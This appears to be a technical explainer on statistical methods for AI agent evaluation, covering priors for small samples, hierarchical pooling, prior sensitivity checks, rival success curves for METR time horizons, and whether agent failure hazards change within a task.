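With uniform priors, the probability that the newer of the two checkpoints has the higher success rate is 90%. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends declaring a difference only when the two intervals don't overlap, and by that rule ten attempts each aren't enough to rank them. The paper also allows analysts to reuse earlier evidence as a prior "when justified". Using the first checkpoint's 3 in 10 as the prior for the second would narrow the second's interval to 26% to 66%, but only by assuming that nothing had changed between them, which is what the comparison is meant to test.

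Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors so that only the benchmark results determine the error bars. They warn that a more informative prior gives tighter intervals but can introduce bias if it is wrong. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), however, argue in *HiBayES* that a uniform prior is often unreasonable, because evaluators usually know something about how hard a test is and how similar systems have done. They recommend mildly informative priors instead.

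For ten runs, the cautious choice is to report results under the uniform prior and at least one other. A uniform prior on the success rate for one-hour tasks still favors some time horizons over others. If the slope is 0.6 per doubling, it puts half its probability on 50% horizons between 17 minutes and 3.6 hours. Analysts who want no explicit prior can use the Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues also recommend. It gives 11% to 60%, 31% to 83% and 0% to 28% for the three results, close to the uniform prior's intervals.

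*Controlling Uncertainty of Empirical First-Passage Times in the Small-Sample Regime* (2023) argues that Bayesian methods don't by themselves solve the problems of small samples, contrary to a common belief. Bayesian intervals can be calculated from a small sample, but the theorem that makes them independent of the prior applies only as the sample grows large.

### Borrowing from other tasks and agents

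An evaluator with ten runs on each of many tasks can use the other tasks as a source of prior information. Luettgau and colleagues, who work at AISI, built HiBayES for this purpose. It fits *hierarchical* models, which estimate a separate success rate for each group of results and, at the same time, the distribution from which those rates come:

log-odds of success in group j = θⱼ, where θⱼ ~ Normal(μ, σ).

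Here μ is the average log-odds across groups and σ is how much the groups differ. Each estimate moves from the group's own results towards μ, and it moves further when the group has few results or when σ is small. Statisticians call this partial pooling, or shrinkage. The groups can also be nested. In one of the paper's examples, this means that a low score on one reasoning benchmark lowers the estimate for the other.

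Suppose an agent's success rates on similar tasks centre on 50%, and it fails all ten runs on a new task. If σ is 1, the posterior for the new task peaks at a success rate of about 16%. If σ is 0.1, it peaks at 49%, so the ten failures barely change the estimate.

HiBayES estimates σ from the data, but σ also needs a prior. In several examples, Luettgau and colleagues use one that puts 95% of its probability below 0.2. If the average success rate is 50%, a σ of 0.2 means that most groups have success rates between 45% and 55%. The researchers call their priors mildly informative, and this one did no harm in their first example. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, a gap of 1.8 in log-odds, and with 1,257 and 6,768 items the data easily outweighed the prior. Ten runs per group would counter the prior much less, and two groups provide little information about σ however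 many runs each has.

Partial pooling also assumes that the groups are *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing the results, the analyst has no reason to expect one group to do better than another, so swapping their labels would leave the prior unchanged. This assumption is what makes results from the other groups relevant to a new one. The assumption fails if the new task takes people thirty hours and the others take one, and pooling then pulls the estimate for the new task too high. Pooling also pulls the estimate for a new agent too low if that agent is stronger than earlier ones. The error is worst when the agent has had few runs, as is often the case for expensive new systems.

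Including known differences between tasks in a model weakens the assumption that the tasks are exchangeable. Luettgau and colleagues did this for four AI systems, which they ran about ten times on each of the 165 tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for agents. The agents mostly passed every run of a task or failed every run. The model's log-odds of success depended on the system, the task's difficulty level, the reasoning effort and a term for the individual task, so Luettgau and colleagues only had to assume that tasks were exchangeable within a difficulty level. Each task also had its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and the model predicted the data better with this extra variation than without it. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every difficulty level and o1 at all but the hardest.

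The paper describes its estimates as robust even with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* offers some support for this claim. On an agent benchmark, its hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that redraws whole clusters. But stability alone is weak evidence of accuracy, because a tight prior also keeps a wrong estimate stable.

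One of the HiBayES decision rules treats two systems as equivalent if one system's interval lies entirely inside the other's, which is risky with few runs. Under the uniform prior, an agent that passes 3 of 10 runs has an interval of 11% to 61%, and one that passes 500 of 1,000 has an interval of 47% to 53%. The two would count as equivalent under this rule, although the first agent's true success rate could easily be 20%.

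### Checking how much the prior contributed

Luettgau and colleagues recommend *prior predictive checks*, which calculate what results the prior would lead us to expect. Under the sceptical prior, an agent has a 12% chance of finishing the network attack in three or more of ten attempts, but less than a 1% chance of finishing in six or more. That prior was compatible with AISI's April result but made the later one very unlikely. As the table above shows, after 6 passes in 10, the sceptic's 95% interval stops at 57%, below the observed rate of 60%.

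After the fit, an analyst can plot each parameter's prior and posterior together. Moss did this in a reanalysis of METR's results, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026). One of the growth curves he tried had a finite-time singularity, meaning that ability becomes infinite on a particular date. The program returned a full posterior for that date, but the posterior "didn't really move from the prior at all". Moss concluded that the data were uninformative about the date and left this curve out of his forecasts.

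He didn't test how sensitive the rest of his fit was to the priors, explaining that with so much data he wouldn't expect them to matter much. That is plausible for parameters that many results help estimate. But the singularity date came from the same large data set, so having many rows doesn't guarantee that the prior matters little for any particular parameter.

A posterior that has moved can also be misleading. One example is the agent whose results determined only its capability minus an unknown offset, c − δ = 3. If both parameters have normal priors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then even with unlimited runs the posterior for c has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.7. It has shifted and narrowed, although the data can't separate c from δ. The mean is 1.5 because the priors are equally wide and so attribute half of the difference to each parameter. If the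 analyst narrows the prior on δ to a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean for c rises to 2.97. Varying the prior therefore reveals a dependence that the plot would not show.

Refitting a large model under many priors takes time. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, offer a quicker test:

1. Fit the model once and keep the draws from the posterior.
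2. Raise the prior to a power α slightly above or below 1, which strengthens or weakens it. To avoid refitting, reweight each draw by its prior density to the power α − 1.
3. Do the same with the likelihood, which acts like adding or removing data.
4. Measure how far the posterior moves in each case.

They suggest treating a sensitivity of 0.05 or more on their distance measure as a warning. For a normal posterior, that corresponds roughly to the mean moving by 0.3 standard deviations when α doubles.

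The calculation can be done by hand with the beta distribution, and α is set to 2 to make the changes easy to see. The first three rows use the sceptical prior for AISI's results. The last row uses a Beta(1, 999) prior and is based on an example from Kallioinen and colleagues, in which earlier research puts the rate of an event near 1 in 1,000 and 100 new observations include no such events.

| Result | Posterior mean | With the prior squared | With the likelihood squared |
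|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 5% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| 3 of 10 | 20% | 14% | 23% |
| 6 of 10 | 35% | 25% | 43% |
| 0 of 100, expected rate near 0.1% | 0.091% | 0.048% | 0.083% |

For 6 of 10, strengthening the prior lowers the estimate by almost a standard deviation, and strengthening the likelihood raises it. Kallioinen and colleagues call this pattern prior-data conflict. In the bottom row, squaring the prior nearly halves the estimate, while squaring the likelihood hardly changes it. The data there are too weak to outweigh the prior, so anyone reporting the estimate needs to defend the prior. A uniform prior would have given a mean of 1%, more than ten times the estimate in that row.

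A flat prior stays flat at any power, so power-scaling can't detect dependence on the uniform prior. It also can't detect dependence on a slope that the analyst has fixed. Power-scaling makes a prior stronger or weaker but can't move its centre independently. In a hierarchical model, the analyst should scale only the top-level priors, such as those on μ and σ, because scaling the group distribution as well would count some changes twice. Scaling the likelihood imitates more runs within each group, not more groups.

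Kallioinen and colleagues also caution against adjusting a prior until the warnings stop. A conflict between the prior and the data is a reason to change a default prior that nobody chose deliberately. If the prior came from real knowledge, the analyst should first find out why the data conflict with it. For the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint, an obvious explanation is that the sceptical prior was based on weaker systems.

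## Comparing success curves that fit about equally well

Testing different priors leaves the equation for the success curve untouched, and the equation can change the answer just as much. The logistic curve is only one of many curves that fall from 1 towards 0 as tasks get longer. Two others, like the logistic, have a 50% horizon h and one parameter for steepness:

Weibull: p = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

Cauchy: p = 1/2 + arctan(b(log h − log t))/π

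The table shows what each curve predicts for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. All three are equally steep at 12 hours, which requires a logistic slope of 0.58 per doubling, κ = 0.6 and b = 0.65.

| Human time | Logistic | Weibull | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.6% | 98.7% | 92.7% |
| 15 minutes | 96% | 93% | 88% |
| 2 hours | 82% | 79% | 78% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30 hours | 32% | 30% | 33% |
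| 120 hours | 13% | 6% | 19% |

The curves stay within about four percentage points of each other for tasks between 2 and 30 hours long, so a few dozen tasks in that range could hardly distinguish them. They differ much more for very short and very long tasks. The Cauchy curve predicts 17 times as many failures as the logistic at one minute, and three times as many successes as the Weibull at 120 hours.

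### METR's eleven alternatives

In March 2026 METR fitted eleven alternatives to its usual logistic curve. They depart from it in different ways:

- The shared-slope logistic gives all agents the same slope and estimates only the horizon separately.
- The reliability ceiling multiplies the logistic prediction by 0.995, so that even the easiest task has a failure rate of at least 1 in 200.
- The beta-binomial version keeps the ceiling and lets an agent's runs on one task resemble each other. If the predicted success rate is 50%, eight independent runs would all fail 0.4% of the time. With METR's setting, they would all fail 2.3% of the time.
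- The Cauchy and Weibull curves replace the logistic shape.
- Two least-squares fits, one logistic and one Cauchy, minimize squared error instead of maximizing the likelihood. A failure where the curve predicted 99.9% success then counts four times as much as one where it predicted 50%. In the log-likelihood it counts ten times as much.
- Four nonparametric fits assume no equation for the whole curve. Two of them, a monotone spline and isotonic regression, only require that success never rises with task length. The other two, a local regression called LOESS and a rolling average, do not require even that.

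For Claude Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon. Estimates for other systems generally varied less. For recent systems, most alternatives gave 50% horizons up to 35% shorter than the usual curve did, and many gave 80% horizons up to 100% longer. The published 50% figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore towards the top of the range. METR warns that it spent little time on each alternative and may have set some up badly or made mistakes.

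METR shows the individual estimates in charts, but the same post also gives four of them after a correction for errors in the human times, with the percentage change that the correction made. Undoing the correction gives these approximate values for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 7.2 hours |
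| Logistic with ceiling | 11.2 hours | 77 minutes | 7.0 hours |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 68 minutes | 7.5 hours |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes | 5.8 hours |

Replacing the logistic shape with the Weibull changes the 50% horizon by only 7%, while sharing the slope cuts it by 30%. Leaving out the 34 public tasks cuts it by 31% to 40%, depending on the curve. This supports METR's view that task selection creates more uncertainty than the analysis.

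### How failures on short tasks lengthen a horizon

When all of Claude Opus 4.6's runs on tasks under 15 minutes were counted as successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, but its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. A small example reproduces both changes. Suppose an agent attempts 300 tasks once each, 100 at each of three lengths, and fails five of the two-minute tasks. We fit a logistic curve to the results, then change those five failures to successes and fit it again.

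| | Original passes | Original curve | Changed passes | New curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95 of 100 | 95.6% | 100 of 100 | 98.2% |
| 30 minutes | 85 of 100 | 83.9% | 85 of 100 | 88.7% |
| 7.5 hours | 55 of 100 | 55.6% | 55 of 100 | 53.2% |
| 50% horizon | | 11.5 hours | | 9.0 hours |
| 80% horizon | | 49 minutes | | 77 minutes |

It is easiest to follow the mechanism by starting from the new curve and putting the five failures back:

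1. The new curve predicts about two failures at 2 minutes. Five failures would be surprising, and each lowers the log-likelihood by 4.0, so the fit improves if the curve predicts more failures there.
2. The curve could do this by shifting towards shorter tasks without changing its slope, but it would then predict too few passes at 7.5 hours. It has to become flatter.
3. A flatter curve predicts less success on short tasks and more on long ones. At 7.5 hours the prediction rises from 53.2% to 55.6%, although the results at that length are the same.
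4. There are no results beyond 7.5 hours to hold the curve down. It starts slightly higher there and falls more slowly, so it reaches 50% at 11.5 hours instead of 9.0.

The 80% horizon shrinks because the failures lower the part of the curve where it lies. For Claude Opus 4.6, the two pairs of horizons imply a slope of about 0.4 per doubling with the real results and more than 0.6 with the altered ones.

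METR saw a substantial drop in the 50% horizon only for this system, probably because its horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks. A weaker agent fails many of the long tasks, and those failures limit how high a flatter curve can go.

The 9-hour estimate from the altered results is a diagnostic, not a correction, because the agent really did fail some short tasks. A curve that allows for such failures is a better remedy. With METR's ceiling, one failed run can lower the log-likelihood by at most about 5.3, whereas the ordinary logistic curve sets no limit. But the ceiling only reduced the 50% horizon from 12.0 to 11.2 hours, which suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 failed short tasks more often than the 1 in 200 the ceiling allows for.

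### Predicting task families left out of the fit

A flexible curve can follow accidents in the data, so a close fit to the results is weak evidence for it. METR therefore compared the curves by how well they predicted results they had not been fitted to:

1. Take one agent and one task family, and remove all of that agent's runs on the family.
2. Fit the curve to the remaining results.
3. Predict the agent's success rate on each task in the removed family.
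4. Compare the predictions with the real results, using both squared error and log-likelihood.
5. Repeat for every agent and family, and average the errors with the same family weights as in METR's usual fit.

If METR had removed only one task at a time, near-copies from the same family would have stayed in the data, and a curve that overfit them would have seemed to predict the removed task well.

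The shared-slope logistic had the smallest error on both measures. The Weibull, LOESS and most of the other logistic fits had errors close to one another. METR also tried pulling the agents' slopes towards their average, and predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger, up to and including a single slope for all agents. The agents' true slopes could still differ, with separate slopes predicting worse because estimating each one from a limited set of tasks adds more error than it removes.

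In METR's test, the other agents' runs on the removed family stayed in the data. Those runs could influence the shared slope but not a separate one, which gave the shared slope a small advantage. Nguyen and Fithian removed this advantage by dividing the 79 families into five groups and leaving out one group at a time for all agents. The shared slope still beat separate slopes on 11 of their 12 measures.

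How the data are divided may also explain a conflicting result for isotonic regression, which METR did not list among the curves that did about equally well. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, a 2026 personal project by guyko81, reports that isotonic regression beat METR's logistic curve in a five-part test on 18 systems, with an average squared error of 0.1115 against 0.1212. guyko81 doesn't say whether each task family was kept within one part. If families were split, a curve made of small steps could have benefited from being fitted to similar tasks of similar length.

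A better average score also doesn't establish that the shared slope gives the right horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. The agent's predicted success rate on 16-hour tasks is 46% with its own slope and 37% with the shared slope. If 46% were correct, an evaluator would need roughly 180 independent 16-hour tasks before the results favoured it over 37% by 20 to 1 on average, and METR's suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Short tasks are more numerous and provide much of the evidence about the slope. At 15 minutes, the predictions are 91% with the agent's own slope and 95% with the shared slope. But results on short tasks affect the estimated horizon only through the assumption that one logistic curve describes both short and long tasks.

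### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

With enough data in the right place, an evaluator can tell rival curves apart. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian compared two new statistical models with the shared-slope logistic, using results from 26 AI systems. The first keeps the shared slope but replaces log human time with their shared spline f, a single shape estimated from the results of all 26 systems. METR had also tried splines, but fitted one to each system separately, and Nguyen and Fithian suspect that this is why METR's splines did not beat the logistic curve.

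The second is an item response model, which also estimates a difficulty for each task:

difficulty of task i = f(log₂ tᵢ) + family effect + task effect

log-odds that system j succeeds = αⱼ − β × difficulty of task i

Here αⱼ is the ability of system j. Two tasks that each take people an hour can now differ in difficulty, and tasks in one family tend to differ from the average in the same direction. The model also lets a system's runs on one task resemble each other, as METR's beta-binomial version does. To get a success curve, Nguyen and Fithian average the predicted success rate over the range of difficulties for each human time.

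They scored the predictions in four ways. Two were the log-likelihood and the squared error, also called the Brier score. The other two were scores for evaluating the 50% and 80% horizons directly. For a success level q, the penalty is q for a failed run on a task shorter than the estimated horizon, and 1 − q for a successful run on a longer task. Suppose q is 80% and an agent's true success rate on a task is 90%. The expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 if the task is inside the 80% horizon and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 if it is outside. If the true rate is 70%, the expected penalty is 0.24 inside and 0.14 outside. The expected penalty is therefore lowest when the horizon separates tasks with success rates above 80% from those below. Because the score at a single level is noisy, they averaged it over levels within five percentage points.

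Each score came in three versions, which weighted tasks equally, families equally, or families by the square root of their size. This gave 12 measures, and both new models had better point estimates than the shared-slope logistic on all of them. The measures use the same runs and overlap heavily, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 12 independent tests would be. For most individual systems, the 95% interval for the second model's improvement included zero, so the evidence for that improvement comes from pooling the systems.

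Much of the improvement came from systems with 50% horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. The spline is almost flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A logistic curve has to keep falling at the same rate across that range, and its predictions visibly miss the pass rates of these systems.

Where a success curve is flat, a small gain in ability can move the 50% horizon a long way. According to Nguyen and Fithian, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The isotonic fits by guyko81 show such a jump between two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released four months apart. The 50% horizon tripled from 14.5 to 45.4 minutes, while the 80% horizon rose only from 2.0 to 2.4 minutes.

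METR's published horizons remain a good measure of general ability. After rescaling, the abilities αⱼ from the item response model match them almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the model's own horizons do. Nguyen and Fithian explain that each system's ability estimate depends on its results across the whole suite, where a straight line is a good enough approximation. The published horizons may therefore rank AI systems well even where they poorly estimate the task length at which a system succeeds half the time.

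For the strongest systems, all three fits are nearly the same. The new models settle a question about systems with horizons of a few minutes, but they don't help much in choosing between horizons of 8 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. This is because two estimates of the 50% horizon score differently only on tasks whose human times lie between them, and few tasks in the suite take between 8 and 12 hours.

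### Success rates near certainty

Many uses of AI need success rates far above 50%, and the choice of curve matters most at those rates. Hamilton (2026) fitted logistic and Weibull curves to METR's results for 14 AI systems, and each curve fitted better for seven. He compared them with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters, but both curves have two parameters per system, so only the likelihoods affect the comparison for each system. A hierarchical version covering all the systems slightly favoured the logistic. He repeated the analysis in February 2026 with METR's newer data, and the two fits were still about equally good.

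The two curves gave nearly the same horizons for success rates between 20% and 80%, but the Weibull horizons were far shorter at high success rates. Hamilton reports a tenfold gap "at 99.9% success" and then a hundredfold gap, also at 99.9%, so at least one of those percentages must be wrong. Ord discusses the same analysis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and puts the gap at twentyfold for 99% success.

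The equations give a rough check. For a success rate q, the horizons are

logistic: h((1 − q)/q)^(1/β)

Weibull: h(log₂(1/q))^(1/κ).

With the parameters from the first table, where the curves are equally steep at 50%, the logistic horizon is 5 times the Weibull horizon at 99% success and 13 times at 99.9%. These ratios are very sensitive to steepness. Making the logistic curve about a third steeper while keeping κ at 0.6 raises them to 20 and 120. The steeper curve agrees with Ord's figure. It would also fit if Hamilton meant tenfold at 99% and a hundredfold at 99.9%, which is the most likely correction, though the exact factors are uncertain.

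For the agent with a 12-hour horizon, three curves that nearly agree between 2 and 30 hours give very different 99% horizons. The matched logistic curve gives 3 minutes and the Weibull gives 37 seconds. The matched Cauchy curve gives far less than a billionth of a second, because it allows for so many failures on easy tasks.

More short tasks would help, but an evaluator would need many. At one minute, the matched logistic and Weibull curves predict failure rates of 0.4% and 1.3%. If the Weibull were right, it would take nearly 500 independent one-minute tasks for the results to favour it by 20 to 1 on average. Even then, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 99.1% would predict the same failure rate at one minute as the Weibull, so the evaluator would need tasks of several short lengths to tell those two apart. METR gives similar reasons for not publishing 99% horizons, which would require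 many more tasks, most of them very short, and would be more sensitive to the choice of method and to broken tasks. If one task in a hundred is broken, even a perfect agent passes only 99%.

Evidence from short tasks also may not carry over to long ones. Hamilton notes that short and long tasks differ in kind as well as length, so an agent's rare failures on easy tasks may reveal little about its rare successes on very hard ones. He finds the Weibull a more natural account of how agents fail, even though the logistic fits marginally better. Ord also slightly favours the Weibull, because he found it more plausible before seeing the data. He concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

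### Differences that predictive scores cannot detect

A predictive score compares curves only where there are results. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so the predictions of 6%, 13% and 19% at 120 hours in the first table don't affect the scores. Leaving out task families doesn't change this, because the left-out tasks are also no longer than 30 hours. The same problem affects forecasts of progress over time. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss found that four growth curves had similar predictive scores and similar estimates for the past but gave very different forecasts.

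Nonparametric curves make the missing data easier to see. When METR added simulated errors to the human times, some LOESS curves for Claude Opus 4.6 never fell to 50%, so they gave no horizon. A falling logistic curve always reaches 50% at some task length, even if that length is far beyond the longest task.

Most of these scores also evaluate each prediction separately, so they can miss patterns across AI systems and tasks. In the recorded talk *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Ududec looked for such patterns in METR's data by subtracting the logistic predictions from the observed success rates and checking whether the errors were correlated. Groups of AI systems tended to do better or worse than predicted on the same tasks, which should not happen if human time captures everything that makes a task hard. A different model, which treats a task as a series of necessary steps and includes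 task effects, removed the correlations between systems but not those between tasks. He was unsure whether the remaining correlations came from the selection of tasks or from something missing in the model.

An analyst can score patterns like these by the probability that a statistical model gives to the whole table of results at once. Nguyen and Fithian point out that a model can do well on this measure and still estimate the success curves badly. An analyst who wants a time horizon therefore needs to check the curves separately.

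No score can distinguish observationally equivalent models, because they give every possible result the same probability. Suppose an agent attempts each two-hour task only once. In one model, it has a 50% chance of passing every task; in another, it always passes a random half of the tasks and always fails the rest. Both models predict the same results however many tasks the agent attempts, and only repeated runs on the same task would distinguish them. Similarly, a Weibull curve with κ below 1 can describe either an agent that becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task, or one whose failure rate is constant within each task but higher on some tasks than on others.

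## Does an agent's failure rate change during a task, or do tasks differ?

Several analysts have used success curves to draw conclusions about an agent's *hazard*, its rate of failure at each point in a task, given that it has not failed already. METR's data don't show the hazard directly, because the scorer records only whether a finished run passed. Analysts have to infer it from the difference in success rates between short and long tasks.

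### From a constant hazard to a falling one

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest pattern, a constant hazard. For each minute of work that a task would take a human, the agent has the same chance of going wrong, so its success rate falls exponentially with the task's length:

p = 2^(−t/h).

The 50% horizon h is then a half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that passes 50% of one-hour tasks passes 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. The curve has only one parameter, so the 50% horizon determines every other horizon. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times as long, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon is 59 minutes, the predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes, compared with METR's earlier estimate of 15 minutes.

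Ord suggested that agents may fail more often on longer tasks because a task is a chain of steps, and failing any one step fails the task. A constant hazard would also suggest that agents are not very good at recovering from their mistakes. He drew exponential curves over METR's charts, judged that they fitted about as well as METR's own, and asked for a formal comparison.

Hamilton fitted Weibull curves, which are the same as Ord's curve when their steepness parameter κ is 1. If we read the curve as describing what happens during a task, a κ below 1 means that the hazard falls as the task goes on, and a κ above 1 means that it rises. Every fitted κ was below 1, at about 0.37 for humans and mostly around 0.6 for AI systems.

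In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant-hazard assumption because κ was significantly below 1 for every system, which he took to mean that agents' hazards decline during a task. With a κ of 0.6, an agent is predicted to pass 20% of tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 6% under a constant hazard. On tasks a quarter as long as the horizon, it is predicted to pass 74% instead of 84%.

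The data can test these predictions because they are about success rates on tasks of a given length. The claim that the hazard declines *during* a task also assumes that tasks of the same length are equally hard for the agent. Ord had pointed out in a footnote to his 2025 paper that averaging over tasks with different constant hazards gives a curve that looks like one produced by a declining hazard.

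### Mixing easy and hard tasks

Suppose that half of the tasks at every length are easy for an agent and half are hard. The agent has a 10% chance of failing in each hour of human time on an easy task and a 50% chance on a hard one. Neither rate changes as the task goes on.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Share of successes that are on easy tasks |
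|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 64% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 76% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 6% | 36% | 91% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 0.4% | 22% | 99% |

When all tasks are pooled, the agent has a 30% chance of failing in the first hour. The success rate then drops from 70% to 53%, so an agent that gets through the first hour has a 24% chance of failing in the second. By the ninth hour, the figure is 10%. The pooled failure rate falls toward the rate for easy tasks because almost all of the long tasks the agent passes are easy, but the pooled data alone make the agent seem to become more reliable the longer it works. A Weibull curve drawn through the pooled success rates at 1 and 8 hours has a κ of 0.70 and misses the rates at 2 and 4 hours by only about three percentage points.

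*A Compounded Probability Model for Decreasing Hazard and its Inferential Properties* (2020) credits Proschan with introducing this effect in 1963. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give the example of released prisoners, who become less likely to reoffend as time passes. This can happen even if each person's risk is constant, because people at higher risk reoffend early and leave the sample. In their illustration, 80% of the population has a constant hazard of 0.06 and 20% has a constant hazard of 0.01. The pooled hazard starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.014 by the end of their chart.

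If each member's relative risk stays fixed, the hazard of a mixed population equals the hazard of a standard individual multiplied by the average relative risk of those still alive (Vaupel and Yashin, *The Deviant Dynamics of Death in Heterogeneous Populations*). That average falls over time because high-risk individuals tend to die first. The rule comes from Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979), who concluded in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality* that standard methods underestimate how fast individuals age because they ignore these differences. For agents, the equivalent mistake would be to underestimate how fast the hazard rises within a task.

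As one case of the rule, suppose every individual's hazard is constant, the average is c, and relative risk follows an exponential distribution. The population's hazard at age t is then c/(1 + ct), and the share still alive is 1/(1 + ct). With h = 1/c, that share is 1/(1 + t/h), which is METR's logistic curve with a slope β of 1. An agent whose hazard is constant during each task but varies between tasks in this way could therefore produce this curve exactly.

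### Which patterns a horizon curve allows

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) extends this result to other slopes and to hazards that rise or fall. The paper is a single-author preprint from November 2026. AI assistants, mainly Claude, did much of the mathematical derivation and wrote the code, and Zhao reports personally checking the proofs and results. The main mathematical results follow from classical ones and have short proofs, so readers can check them. The analysis of METR's data is harder to check without rerunning the code.

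Zhao gives each task a difficulty Z, which stays the same throughout the task, and gives all tasks a shared within-task shape k:

probability of success on a task = exp(−Z(t/s)^k),

where s sets the unit of time. The term Z(t/s)^k is the total hazard that the agent faces over the whole task. If k is 1, each half of the task contributes equally to the total. If k is 2, the second half contributes three times as much as the first, so the hazard is rising. If k is 0.8, the second half contributes 43% of the total, so the hazard is falling. The curve that METR fits is the average of these probabilities over all the difficulties.

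Zhao shows that METR's curve with slope β can come from any within-task shape k that is at least β, and from no smaller one. The reason for the lower limit can be seen on very short tasks:

1. Halving a task's length divides its total hazard by 2^k. The failure rate on the task therefore falls by a factor of at most 2^k, and so does the average failure rate over many tasks.
2. On METR's curve, halving the length of a very short task divides the failure rate by almost exactly 2^β.
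3. The second factor cannot be larger than the first, so k cannot be smaller than β.

There is no upper limit on k, because a wide enough spread of difficulties can flatten the average curve however steeply success falls on each task. If k equals β, the difficulties follow an exponential distribution. If k is larger, their distribution must have such a long tail that its mean is infinite. The infinite mean is needed only to match the logistic curve on tasks of almost no length, so cutting off the extreme tail would hardly change the success rates on tasks that METR can test.

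If β is below 1, the hazard within each task could therefore be falling, constant or rising. If β is exactly 1, it could be constant or rising, and if β is above 1, it must be rising. β is below 1 when the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, exactly 1 when it is a quarter, and above 1 when it is more, so an analyst can tell which case applies from the two published horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 has an estimated 80% horizon of 70 minutes and a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a ratio of about a tenth, so all three patterns are possible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimates are 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of almost exactly a quarter, so its β is very close to 1.

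The same limit applies to Weibull curves, with κ in place of β. A fitted κ of 0.6 shows only that k is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks of very uneven difficulty, each with a constant hazard, a Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.53. The fitted κ was significantly below 1 for every system, which is unlikely to be due to chance, but differences between tasks could still explain it.

The lower κ for humans than for AI systems also has more than one possible explanation. Hamilton read it as a sign that people are better at correcting their errors. But the human results combine people of different skill and tasks of different difficulty, and either kind of variation lowers κ. Ord made the point about skill in 2025, when he noticed that METR's human success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. People succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which implies 6% at 12 hours,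 but the observed rate was above 20%.

This non-identifiability is structural: testing more tasks once each would make β more precise but would not narrow the range of possible k.

### What a second run of the same task adds

In the example with easy and hard tasks, suppose the agent attempts every one-hour task twice. It passes both runs on 81% of the easy tasks and 25% of the hard ones, an average of 53%. That is also its success rate for a single run on two-hour tasks. The rates match because, with a constant hazard, two one-hour runs carry the same total hazard as one two-hour run.

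If all one-hour tasks had instead been equally hard, with a success rate of 70%, the agent would have passed both runs on only 49% of them. We can therefore distinguish the two explanations by running each task twice.

The argument extends to any k:

1. On a task of difficulty Z, one run passes with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k).
2. Two independent runs of that task both pass with probability exp(−2Z(t/s)^k).
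3. Making a task 2^(1/k) times as long doubles its total hazard. The probability in step 2 is therefore the probability of passing a single run of a task that is equally difficult but 2^(1/k) times as long.
4. If difficulties are spread in the same way at every length, averaging over tasks gives

probability that both runs pass at length t = single-run success rate at length 2^(1/k) × t.

On a chart with task length in doublings, the curve for two runs is the single-run curve shifted 1/k doublings towards shorter tasks. The shift is exactly one doubling if the hazard is constant, larger if the hazard falls, and smaller if it rises.

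The table applies this to an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour and a β of 0.8. With one run per task, the agent passes 75% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks, whichever column's assumption is true.

| | k = 0.8 (falling hazard) | k = 1 (constant hazard) | k = 2 (rising hazard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in doublings | 1.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both runs pass, 15-minute tasks | 60% | 64% | 70% |
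| Both runs pass, one-hour tasks | 33% | 36% | 43% |
| Both runs pass, four-hour tasks | 14% | 16% | 20% |
| Task length at which both runs pass half the time | 25 minutes | 30 minutes | 42 minutes |
| At least one of two runs passes, one-hour tasks | 67% | 64% | 57% |

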